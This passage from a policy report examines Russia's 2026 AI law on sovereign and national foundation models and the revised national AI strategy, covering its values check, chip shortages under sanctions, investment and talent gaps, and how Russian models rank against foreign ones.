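| Values | Set in Russia | Partly inherited | Set abroad |

The model trained from scratch is the most independent, but an export ban can weaken that independence over time. The ban can't erase a finished model, though it can stop the developer from buying the chips to train the next one or to serve more users. Over several years, that could do as much damage as a withdrawn service.

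Retraining a Chinese model is far cheaper than training one from scratch, because the expensive first stage is already done. The Russian developer can add knowledge and change how the model answers, but it can't fully check what the Chinese developer put in. Saiga's answers about the war suggest that retraining on Russian text doesn't necessarily make a model's answers match the state's position, so a developer who wanted that would have to train the model for it.

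Running a foreign model on Russian servers prevents data leaks but does little else, unless the model's parameters are open. If the foreign owner only rents the model out and requires regular licence checks, it can still switch the model off, as Putin fears.

### What the 2026 law requires

The law "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies" turns this question of degree into two legal categories, sovereign and national models. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 8 July 2026, and the upper house approved it on 17 July. Putin signed it, and the official portal published it on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law took effect on 1 September, but its provisions on these models are due to start only on 1 March 2027, according to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026)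 by the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group.

The law covers "large foundation models", meaning general-purpose programs with at least one billion parameters that perform intellectual tasks at a human level or above and can serve as a basis for other software. According to Pepeliaev Group, both a sovereign and a national model must meet these conditions:

- The developer is a Russian company in which the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen without a foreign passport controls more than half the votes.
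- The model answers requests and stores data in data centres that are in Russia and belong to a Russian entity.
- The model has passed a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure that the government has to set.

The developer of a sovereign model must be a Russian company at every stage of the model's life and must be able to reproduce the whole process of creating it, including training. For a national model, a Russian company must determine and modify the essential characteristics, but it may use components under an open-source licence. These can include a foreign starting model, according to *State Duma Passes Law on Supporting AI* (2026), an analysis by the user praseodim on the Russian site Linux.org.ru.

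Pepeliaev Group's list of criteria does not mention the origin of chips, so a model trained from scratch on imported chips could qualify as sovereign. A Chinese model retrained by a Russian developer could qualify as national but not sovereign, because the developer could not reproduce the original training. An unmodified foreign model would get neither status, wherever it ran. How much retraining turns a foreign model into a national one will depend on the government's list of essential characteristics.

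Roman Kuznetsov of the digital ministry gave GigaChat as an example of a sovereign model and YandexGPT as an example of a national one, according to *Federation Council Approves Basic AI Law* (2026) in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. A month earlier, *Sber Fits the Sovereign Model, Yandex the National One* (Antipov, 2026) had classified their developers the same way.

Sber's technical paper *GigaChat Family* agrees with this for GigaChat. It describes models that Sber pre-trained itself, so GigaChat belongs with the first case in the table. YandexGPT is harder to place because Kuznetsov's example implies that it uses, or may use, open foreign components, which could be anything from software tools to a complete starting model. Neither product can hold the legal status before March 2027.

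Developers of sovereign and national models must keep them secure, set rules for their operation and maintain enough technical documentation for others to judge their safety. In return, they get access to state data and may train on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that are freely accessible online. Praseodim points out that a developer without sovereign or national status would need licences for much of the same material.

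### Has Putin's rejection of bans held?

In 2023 Putin rejected bans on developing AI, but his reasoning also applies to bans on using foreign models. If a foreign model is better, Russians who are barred from using it will fall behind those with access.

The law contains no general ban on foreign models, but it lets the government decide where only sovereign or national models may be used, with government information systems as the obvious candidate, according to Interfax. In September 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that the law "introduces no bans", then described this power to reserve whole industries for Russian models, as Feshchuk (2026) reported in *Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko*. For an organisation in one of those industries, the restriction would have almost the same effect as a ban. Organisations that already use other models may keep them until 1 September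 2032, according to praseodim.

For ordinary users, by contrast, Putin proposed in November 2026 that every mobile operating system in Russia show a window in which people choose an AI model, "including a domestic one", according to Mamrov (2026) in *Putin Proposes a Choice of AI Models on Smartphones*. CNews' *Putin* (2026), a report in a Russian technology outlet, interprets the proposal as covering both domestic and foreign models. If so, the window would be a reasonable answer to the dominance of whichever assistant a phone's maker has installed, and it would offer foreign models rather than ban them.

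So far, Putin's position has held for consumers but weakened for the state and sensitive industries. Restrictions there are easier to defend than a general ban, because that is where leaks or a sudden loss of service do the most harm. But YouTube's decline shows that the authorities can drive out a foreign service without banning it, and many foreign AI companies exclude Russians anyway.

### Independence or ideological control?

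The law has two official aims, technological independence and the preservation of traditional values, according to *Law on Supporting the Development of AI Technologies*, a presentation by the Association of European Businesses in Russia. Grigorenko has mostly defended the law on grounds of technological independence. He told the upper house that competition was now between countries and that many foreign models restricted access to their services, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported.

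The harshest critics are Ukrainian. *Sovereign Intelligence*, an article by the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, a Kyiv NGO, says the law institutionalises "digital authoritarianism" and predicts that it will turn AI into an automated censor. The article overstates what the law requires. It says the Russian Federation must control a sovereign model's developer, but the criteria listed by Pepeliaev Group allow a private Russian citizen to control it too. It also describes models programmed to distort information, but the law so far provides only for a values check whose rules don't exist yet.

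The critics have a stronger case about incentives. A developer doesn't have to seek sovereign or national status, but without it the developer loses the copyright exemption, the state data and possibly its customers in government and other reserved sectors. Few large Russian developers could accept those losses. *Sovereign Intelligence* also reports that former president Dmitry Medvedev and the head of the presidential human rights council have complained that Russian models are too liberal or not patriotic enough. With officials like these judging the models, the check would probably push answers towards the state's line.

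Others want to go much further than the law. In December 2025 the nationalist ideologue Konstantin Malofeev called for a sovereign AI trained on Orthodox texts, a 16th-century manual of household rules and the works of the ultranationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin, according to Sokolov. Sokolov says Malofeev "crystallized" the Kremlin's vision, but the law's published criteria do not require such a model. They would not clearly exclude it either, because "traditional values" is such a broad term.

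Russian critics have focused on the quality of the regulation. A presidential council on civil legislation objected to the original draft, and the Duma passed a looser framework law meant mainly to encourage developers, as the law firm Denuo reported in *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Batulin, an expert quoted by praseodim, fears that the government will now add so many detailed rules that small companies can't comply. The values check will be one of those rules, and Sber can prepare for it far more easily than a start-up.

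## The revised national strategy and what it has delivered

Russia's own language models trail the best American and Chinese ones by a wide margin. The revised strategy Putin promised in 2023 has done little about the main cause, a shortage of advanced chips. He signed it in February 2024, with targets for 2030. Since then, officials have presented working products and large economic estimates, but have shown much less progress on computing power, money and staff. In November 2026, he proposed rewriting the strategy again.

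### What Putin asked for

Interfax reported four requests from the 2023 speech:

- more fundamental and applied research on generative AI and large language models
- supercomputers with at least ten times the existing capacity
- access to those supercomputers for Russian scientists, with special terms for students and schoolchildren working on AI
- more highly skilled developers

Putin also attached a condition to state research money, according to www1.ru's *Supercomputers, access to technology from the school bench*. Leading companies had to share the cost, test the technology and turn the results into products "competitive compared to leading global models". Putin set this standard himself, so it is fair to judge the strategy by whether Russian models can compete with the leading global ones.

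### The strategy of 2019

Putin approved the first national AI strategy on 10 October 2019. It was to run until 2030, with some goals due by 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy's goals included "leading positions the world over" in AI. One of its seven principles was technological sovereignty, meaning that Russia should be self-sufficient enough in AI, partly by using mostly domestic technology.

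The 2019 strategy already included a similar complaint about monopoly, that a few leading companies or countries were working to dominate the world market and putting up barriers against everyone else. That complaint was commercial, and none of the strategy's seven principles mentions culture or traditional values, so in 2023 Putin was adding a cultural argument to an older economic one.

CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019) criticised the document for having no concrete deadlines, budget or means of enforcement, and only vague measures of progress. The decree did require the government to set aside money in every budget from 2020 to 2030, but it didn't specify an amount.

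### What the 2024 revision changed

Putin's decree of 15 February 2024 made about 40 pages of amendments to the national AI strategy. It added definitions of "large generative models" and "strong artificial intelligence", according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. The original strategy predated ChatGPT and treated language as only one of several AI technologies.

The new text openly acknowledges Russia's problems. TASS listed a lack of computing capacity, underdeveloped domestic AI, and too few skilled people and innovative research projects, which the decree attributes partly to restrictions by "unfriendly" countries. *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024) adds dependence on imported hardware and low use of AI in government. The remedies include grants for developers, support for Russian electronics makers, and discounted computing for researchers, students and start-ups.

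Values are much less prominent in the revised strategy than in the speech about culture in which Putin announced it. Werner's summary names human rights, security, technological sovereignty and competition as key principles. The new indicators it lists cover supercomputer power, economic growth, the market for AI services, research publications, education, skills, public trust and the use of AI by companies. These measurable goals are those of an industrial policy, and none concerns how well a model covers Russian literature or whether its answers reflect traditional values. The formal check on values came later, with the 2026 law.

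The table gives the main targets. The first three come from TASS, and the others come from *How AI is developing in Russia*, an article on Gateway to Russia, a Russian site for foreign readers.

| Indicator | 2022 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI services sold per year | 12 billion roubles | At least 60 billion roubles |
| University graduates in AI per year | 3,000 | 15,500 |
| Citizens' trust in AI | 55% | At least 80% |
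| AI's contribution to GDP | 0.2 trillion roubles | 11.2 trillion roubles |
| Investment in AI | 123 billion roubles | 850 billion roubles |
| Economic sectors ready for AI | 12% | 95% |

Reaching the 80% trust target wouldn't show that AI systems deserved that trust, because advertising could raise trust just as more reliable systems could. The 2019 strategy attributed low trust to the difficulty of understanding how neural networks reach their results, and the revision requires "trusted" AI where there are risks.

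The economic figures also need care. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin valued Russia's AI market in 2022 at almost 650 billion roubles, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*. This is more than fifty times the 12 billion in the table, presumably because the strategy counts a much narrower set of services. The 11.2 trillion roubles is a total up to 2030 and assumes "maximum investments", according to TASS's *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln*. In May 2024 Dmitry Chernyshenko, then awaiting reappointment as deputy prime minister, said the effect had already passed one trillion roubles (TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*). That would be a fivefold rise in less than two years. Any such estimate depends on how much of a company's growth officials choose to credit to AI.

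The readiness of Russian industries for AI is easier to doubt. In 2025 Gref said that the vast majority of them were "millions of light years away from AI". Gokhberg, Turovets and Vishnevsky of Moscow's Higher School of Economics (HSE) found in *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2025) that demand came mainly from big business. They blamed high costs, staff shortages and the poor state of basic digital systems in some industries. The government has tried to compel companies to use AI. Chernyshenko said that those wanting federal subsidies would have to use it, starting in 2024 with those whose revenue exceeded 800 million roubles, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian businesses embrace AI*. Such a rule will raise the number of companies that report using AI, whether or not they find it useful.

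### Does the strategy end in 2030 or 2036?

The current strategy runs to 2030. Confusion about its end date began on 26 November 2026, when Putin proposed renewing it. Balakirev (2026), on Vesti, quotes him as describing the national strategy as "designed to run until 2036", as though the existing strategy already ran until then. The business daily Vedomosti gave the year as 2036 in its headline but 2026 in its summary line, evidently a misprint (*Putin Proposes Updating the National AI Strategy to 2036*).

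Kommersant reported the same proposal but said the existing strategy, signed in 2019 and updated in 2024, runs to 2030. HSE University's *HSE’S Achievements in AI Presented at AIJ* reports that Chernyshenko gave the same end date in December 2024. So 2036 is most likely the end date of the new version Putin wants.

### Computing power

Training a large language model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. This makes computing power the hardest of Putin's requests to meet, and Chernyshenko expected the tenfold increase only by 2030.

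Moscow State University's MSU-270, unveiled in 2023, is one of Russia's most powerful supercomputers. Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* reports that it has about 100 AI chips from a maker the university did not name. T-invariant's *"Sunny Peak" of Sparrow Hills* (2024) found that the university had paid at least 2.8 billion roubles for components, through a Chinese firm that trades on AliExpress. Any academic had been able to apply for time on the machine's predecessors, but only the university's own employees could use MSU-270, the opposite of the wider access Putin requested.

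A hundred chips is very few for this purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes a Russian plan to build up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Even one would have at least a hundred times as many chips as MSU-270. The United States bans the sale of these chips to Russia, so the plan depends on evading the ban on a huge scale.

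The government approved a roadmap for supercomputers in March 2026, more than two years after the speech. Interfax's *Russian govt approves roadmap for developing supercomputer infrastructure* (2026) reported that the roadmap's main aims were common rules for computing centres and a development strategy for the national research network. www1.ru (2026) called the roadmap the first systematic attempt to catch up, and noted that no Russian machine was in the top ten of the November 2024 Top500 ranking. Owners enter that ranking voluntarily, so it may miss some Russian machines.

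Some new computing capacity is on the way, but none of the projects amounts to a tenfold increase. HSE University plans to start a second supercomputer, mainly for AI, by the end of 2026. It says this will make it one of the few Russian universities with two, which suggests how scarce such machines are.

### Chips and the routes around sanctions

After the invasion, the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan banned exports of advanced chips or chipmaking materials to Russia. To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025, reports, citing United Nations trade data, that Russia's imports of graphics processors and other chips essential for AI were 84% below their pre-war level in 2024. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of those imports, up from about 22% in 2021.

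The real fall may be somewhat smaller, since trade statistics can miss goods that middlemen send through third countries. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive now in London, told the Journal that the crucial problem was buying chips "at scale". Scale matters more for training a new chatbot than for running a finished one. Training also requires similar chips, spare parts and technical support.

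Russian factories can't fill the gap soon. bne IntelliNews' *Russia fails to lower dependency on tech imports* reported that Russia could not make the lithography machines that print circuits for advanced chips. The government aimed to go from 90-nanometre to 14-nanometre technology by 2030 (smaller numbers generally mean faster and more efficient chips). The Journal reported a 2030 target of only 28 nanometres, when American chipmakers were already moving to 2 nanometres.

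Gateway House, an Indian foreign-policy think tank, argues that the sanctions helped Russia by making it self-reliant, and cites GigaChat, YandexGPT and a Russian-designed AI chip. The withdrawal of Western services probably did create customers for Russian models, but the import figures show that Russia now buys its hardware from a different foreign supplier. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reaches the same conclusion about hardware and adds that Russian AI increasingly relies on Chinese models.

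### Could the plan close the investment gap?

A week after the speech, Dubow argued in The Moscow Times that Putin's requests were all necessary but "wholly insufficient", because Russia could not match its rivals' spending. The Kremlin had allocated 5.2 billion roubles, about $57 million, to AI research in 2024. Dubow wrote that the US government had allocated fifty times as much in 2022, and that American venture capital firms had invested seven times the US government's sum.

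Earlier cuts had also reduced the Russian sum. In 2019 the digital ministry planned to spend 56.8 billion roubles on AI over five years. By January 2023 the state planned to spend only 24.6 billion up to 2030, and expected funding from outside the budget had fallen from 334 billion to 111 billion, according to Russian Life's *No Money, No AI* (2023).

Dubow's comparison makes Russia look poorer than it was, because the 5.2 billion roubles covers only state support. The strategy's baseline for investment in AI, 123 billion roubles in 2022, is about 24 times as large, and Sber alone was spending around $1 billion a year. A Russian developer backed by a rich state-controlled bank doesn't need much from the research budget.

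Later figures still support Dubow's conclusion. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, the Journal reported, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. If Russia reaches its 2030 investment target of 850 billion roubles, it will be investing about $9 billion at the February 2024 exchange rate, only about 50% more than OpenAI raised in 2024.

Dubow also predicted, largely correctly, that Russia would import Chinese models and settle for being the junior partner. At the start of 2025, Putin ordered the government and Sber to work with China on AI research, and some leading Russian models are now based on Chinese open-weight ones. GigaChat, which Sber trained itself, is the main exception. Using Chinese models saves scarce chips but brings back the foreign influence that Putin said Russia must avoid.

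### Specialists

Russian officials have said at least 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022 alone and have not returned. The labour ministry expects a shortage of more than 400,000 IT workers by 2030. Anna Fedosova, a former Russian technology worker who now runs a company in Prague, told the Journal that 70% to 80% of the country's most talented AI workers had gone. That is one person's estimate, but losing a few hundred leading researchers could harm a language-model project more than losing thousands of ordinary programmers.

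If the number of AI graduates rises steadily from 3,000 a year in 2022 to 15,500 in 2030, Russian universities will produce about 80,000 of them in that time. That is fewer than the number of IT specialists who left Russia in one year, although most of those probably didn't work on AI. In 2026, Gateway to Russia still gave the current figure as just over 3,000 graduates a year, but it may have been repeating the 2022 baseline.

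The state has put effort into training. HSE University created an AI course for executives, which some federal and regional officials had completed by December 2024. Six state-backed research centres finished their first cycle that year, and Chernyshenko announced a competition for new ones that would work on large models. Moscow State University was due to open an AI faculty with 72 students in September 2026, according to Ostrovsky's *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem* (2026). The oligarch Oleg Deripaska helps fund the faculty, and Putin's younger daughter, Katerina Tikhonova, heads the university's AI institute. Ostrovsky objects that such measures draw on a traditional Russian strength, mathematics, but do little about the lack of hardware.

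A deeper objection is that Russia trains good people and then gives them reasons to leave. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) blames weak property rights, dependent courts and the concentration of power. Kiselev's best example is Nebius, a company that Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set up in the Netherlands. In 2025 it signed a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI. A company based in Russia could not have won that contract, because of sanctions and because no global corporation wants Russian agencies to have access to its data.

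Kiselev goes too far in claiming that regimes where a small circle holds all the power are "destined for technological stagnation". China is a counterexample, and Kiselev himself credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with transforming the world economy. Censorship doesn't explain the gap either. Dubow noted that Chinese developers had succeeded under stricter rules than Russia's, including one that bars chatbots from refusing more than 5% of prompts on sensitive topics. The argument about property and courts is more convincing, since it explains why founders and investors leave.

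### How good the Russian models are

The most useful independent comparison is LM Arena, a site where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On its Russian-language ranking, where Russian developers should have an advantage, the best Russian model was 25th in December 2025, behind even older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The ranking lists different versions of a model separately, so 25th place doesn't mean that 24 companies were ahead. It also measures which answers users prefer, and those aren't always the most accurate.

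Developers in all three countries have released newer models since then, so the exact position is out of date. But to catch up, Russian developers would have had to improve their models much faster than their rivals, with far fewer chips.

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares whole national AI industries, ranked Russia 28th out of 36 countries in November 2025. Kiselev calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector.

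The official reply is that Russia is one of the few countries with its own generative models. Putin said this in 2023, and Kirill Solntsev, a Sber executive, repeated it to Gateway to Russia three years later. The claim is true, since most countries have never trained a large language model from scratch. It also matters, because a working domestic model gives Russia something to fall back on if foreign suppliers leave. The model only has to be good enough for that purpose. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, argued at AI Journey that local talent and Russian models could improve the country's standing by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *Russia aims for AI leadership by 2030*.

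But Putin wanted products that could compete with the world's leading models, not just a reserve, and independent evidence indicates that Russia doesn't have any.

### The BRICS alliance, the task force and the next strategy

At AI Journey in December 2024, Putin announced an international AI alliance with partners from BRICS and other countries (President of Russia). The alliance's public work includes an online collection of examples of AI in use and a study of what AI will be like in ten years. This work may help Russian companies find customers, but it doesn't provide them with chips. China is the only BRICS member that could supply chips in large numbers, and Russia was already buying from it.

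The alliance may be more useful for exports. The Atlantic Council suggests that Moscow can offer other governments more freedom to adapt a model's answers to local information and their own political preferences. That could appeal to some governments even if the model were not among the best.

In November 2025 Putin called for a national task force to direct work on generative AI. His two priorities were domestic language models and the infrastructure behind them, including electronic components, data centres and a stable power supply (Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*). By June 2026 he had also established a Presidential Commission on AI, Ostrovsky reported. A year after calling for the task force, he proposed building data centres through public-private partnerships and ordered the development of large and small nuclear plants for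 AI, according to Kommersant. Russia's strong nuclear industry makes energy a sensible thing to build on, but the country still has to find chips for the data centres.

On 26 November 2026, Putin proposed a renewed strategy and a national action plan. He said AI had reached a new level of independence, and that Russia had to reorganise management, production and social services so that people and autonomous systems could work together. This shifts the emphasis from building models to using them, which can still benefit a country a lot even if its own models are second-rank.

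The timing also makes it harder to hold the government to account for the strategy. Putin revised the 2019 version in the year its first goals fell due, and now proposes to replace the 2024 version four years before its targets fall due. If the new text drops or postpones those targets, the government may never have to report whether it met them.
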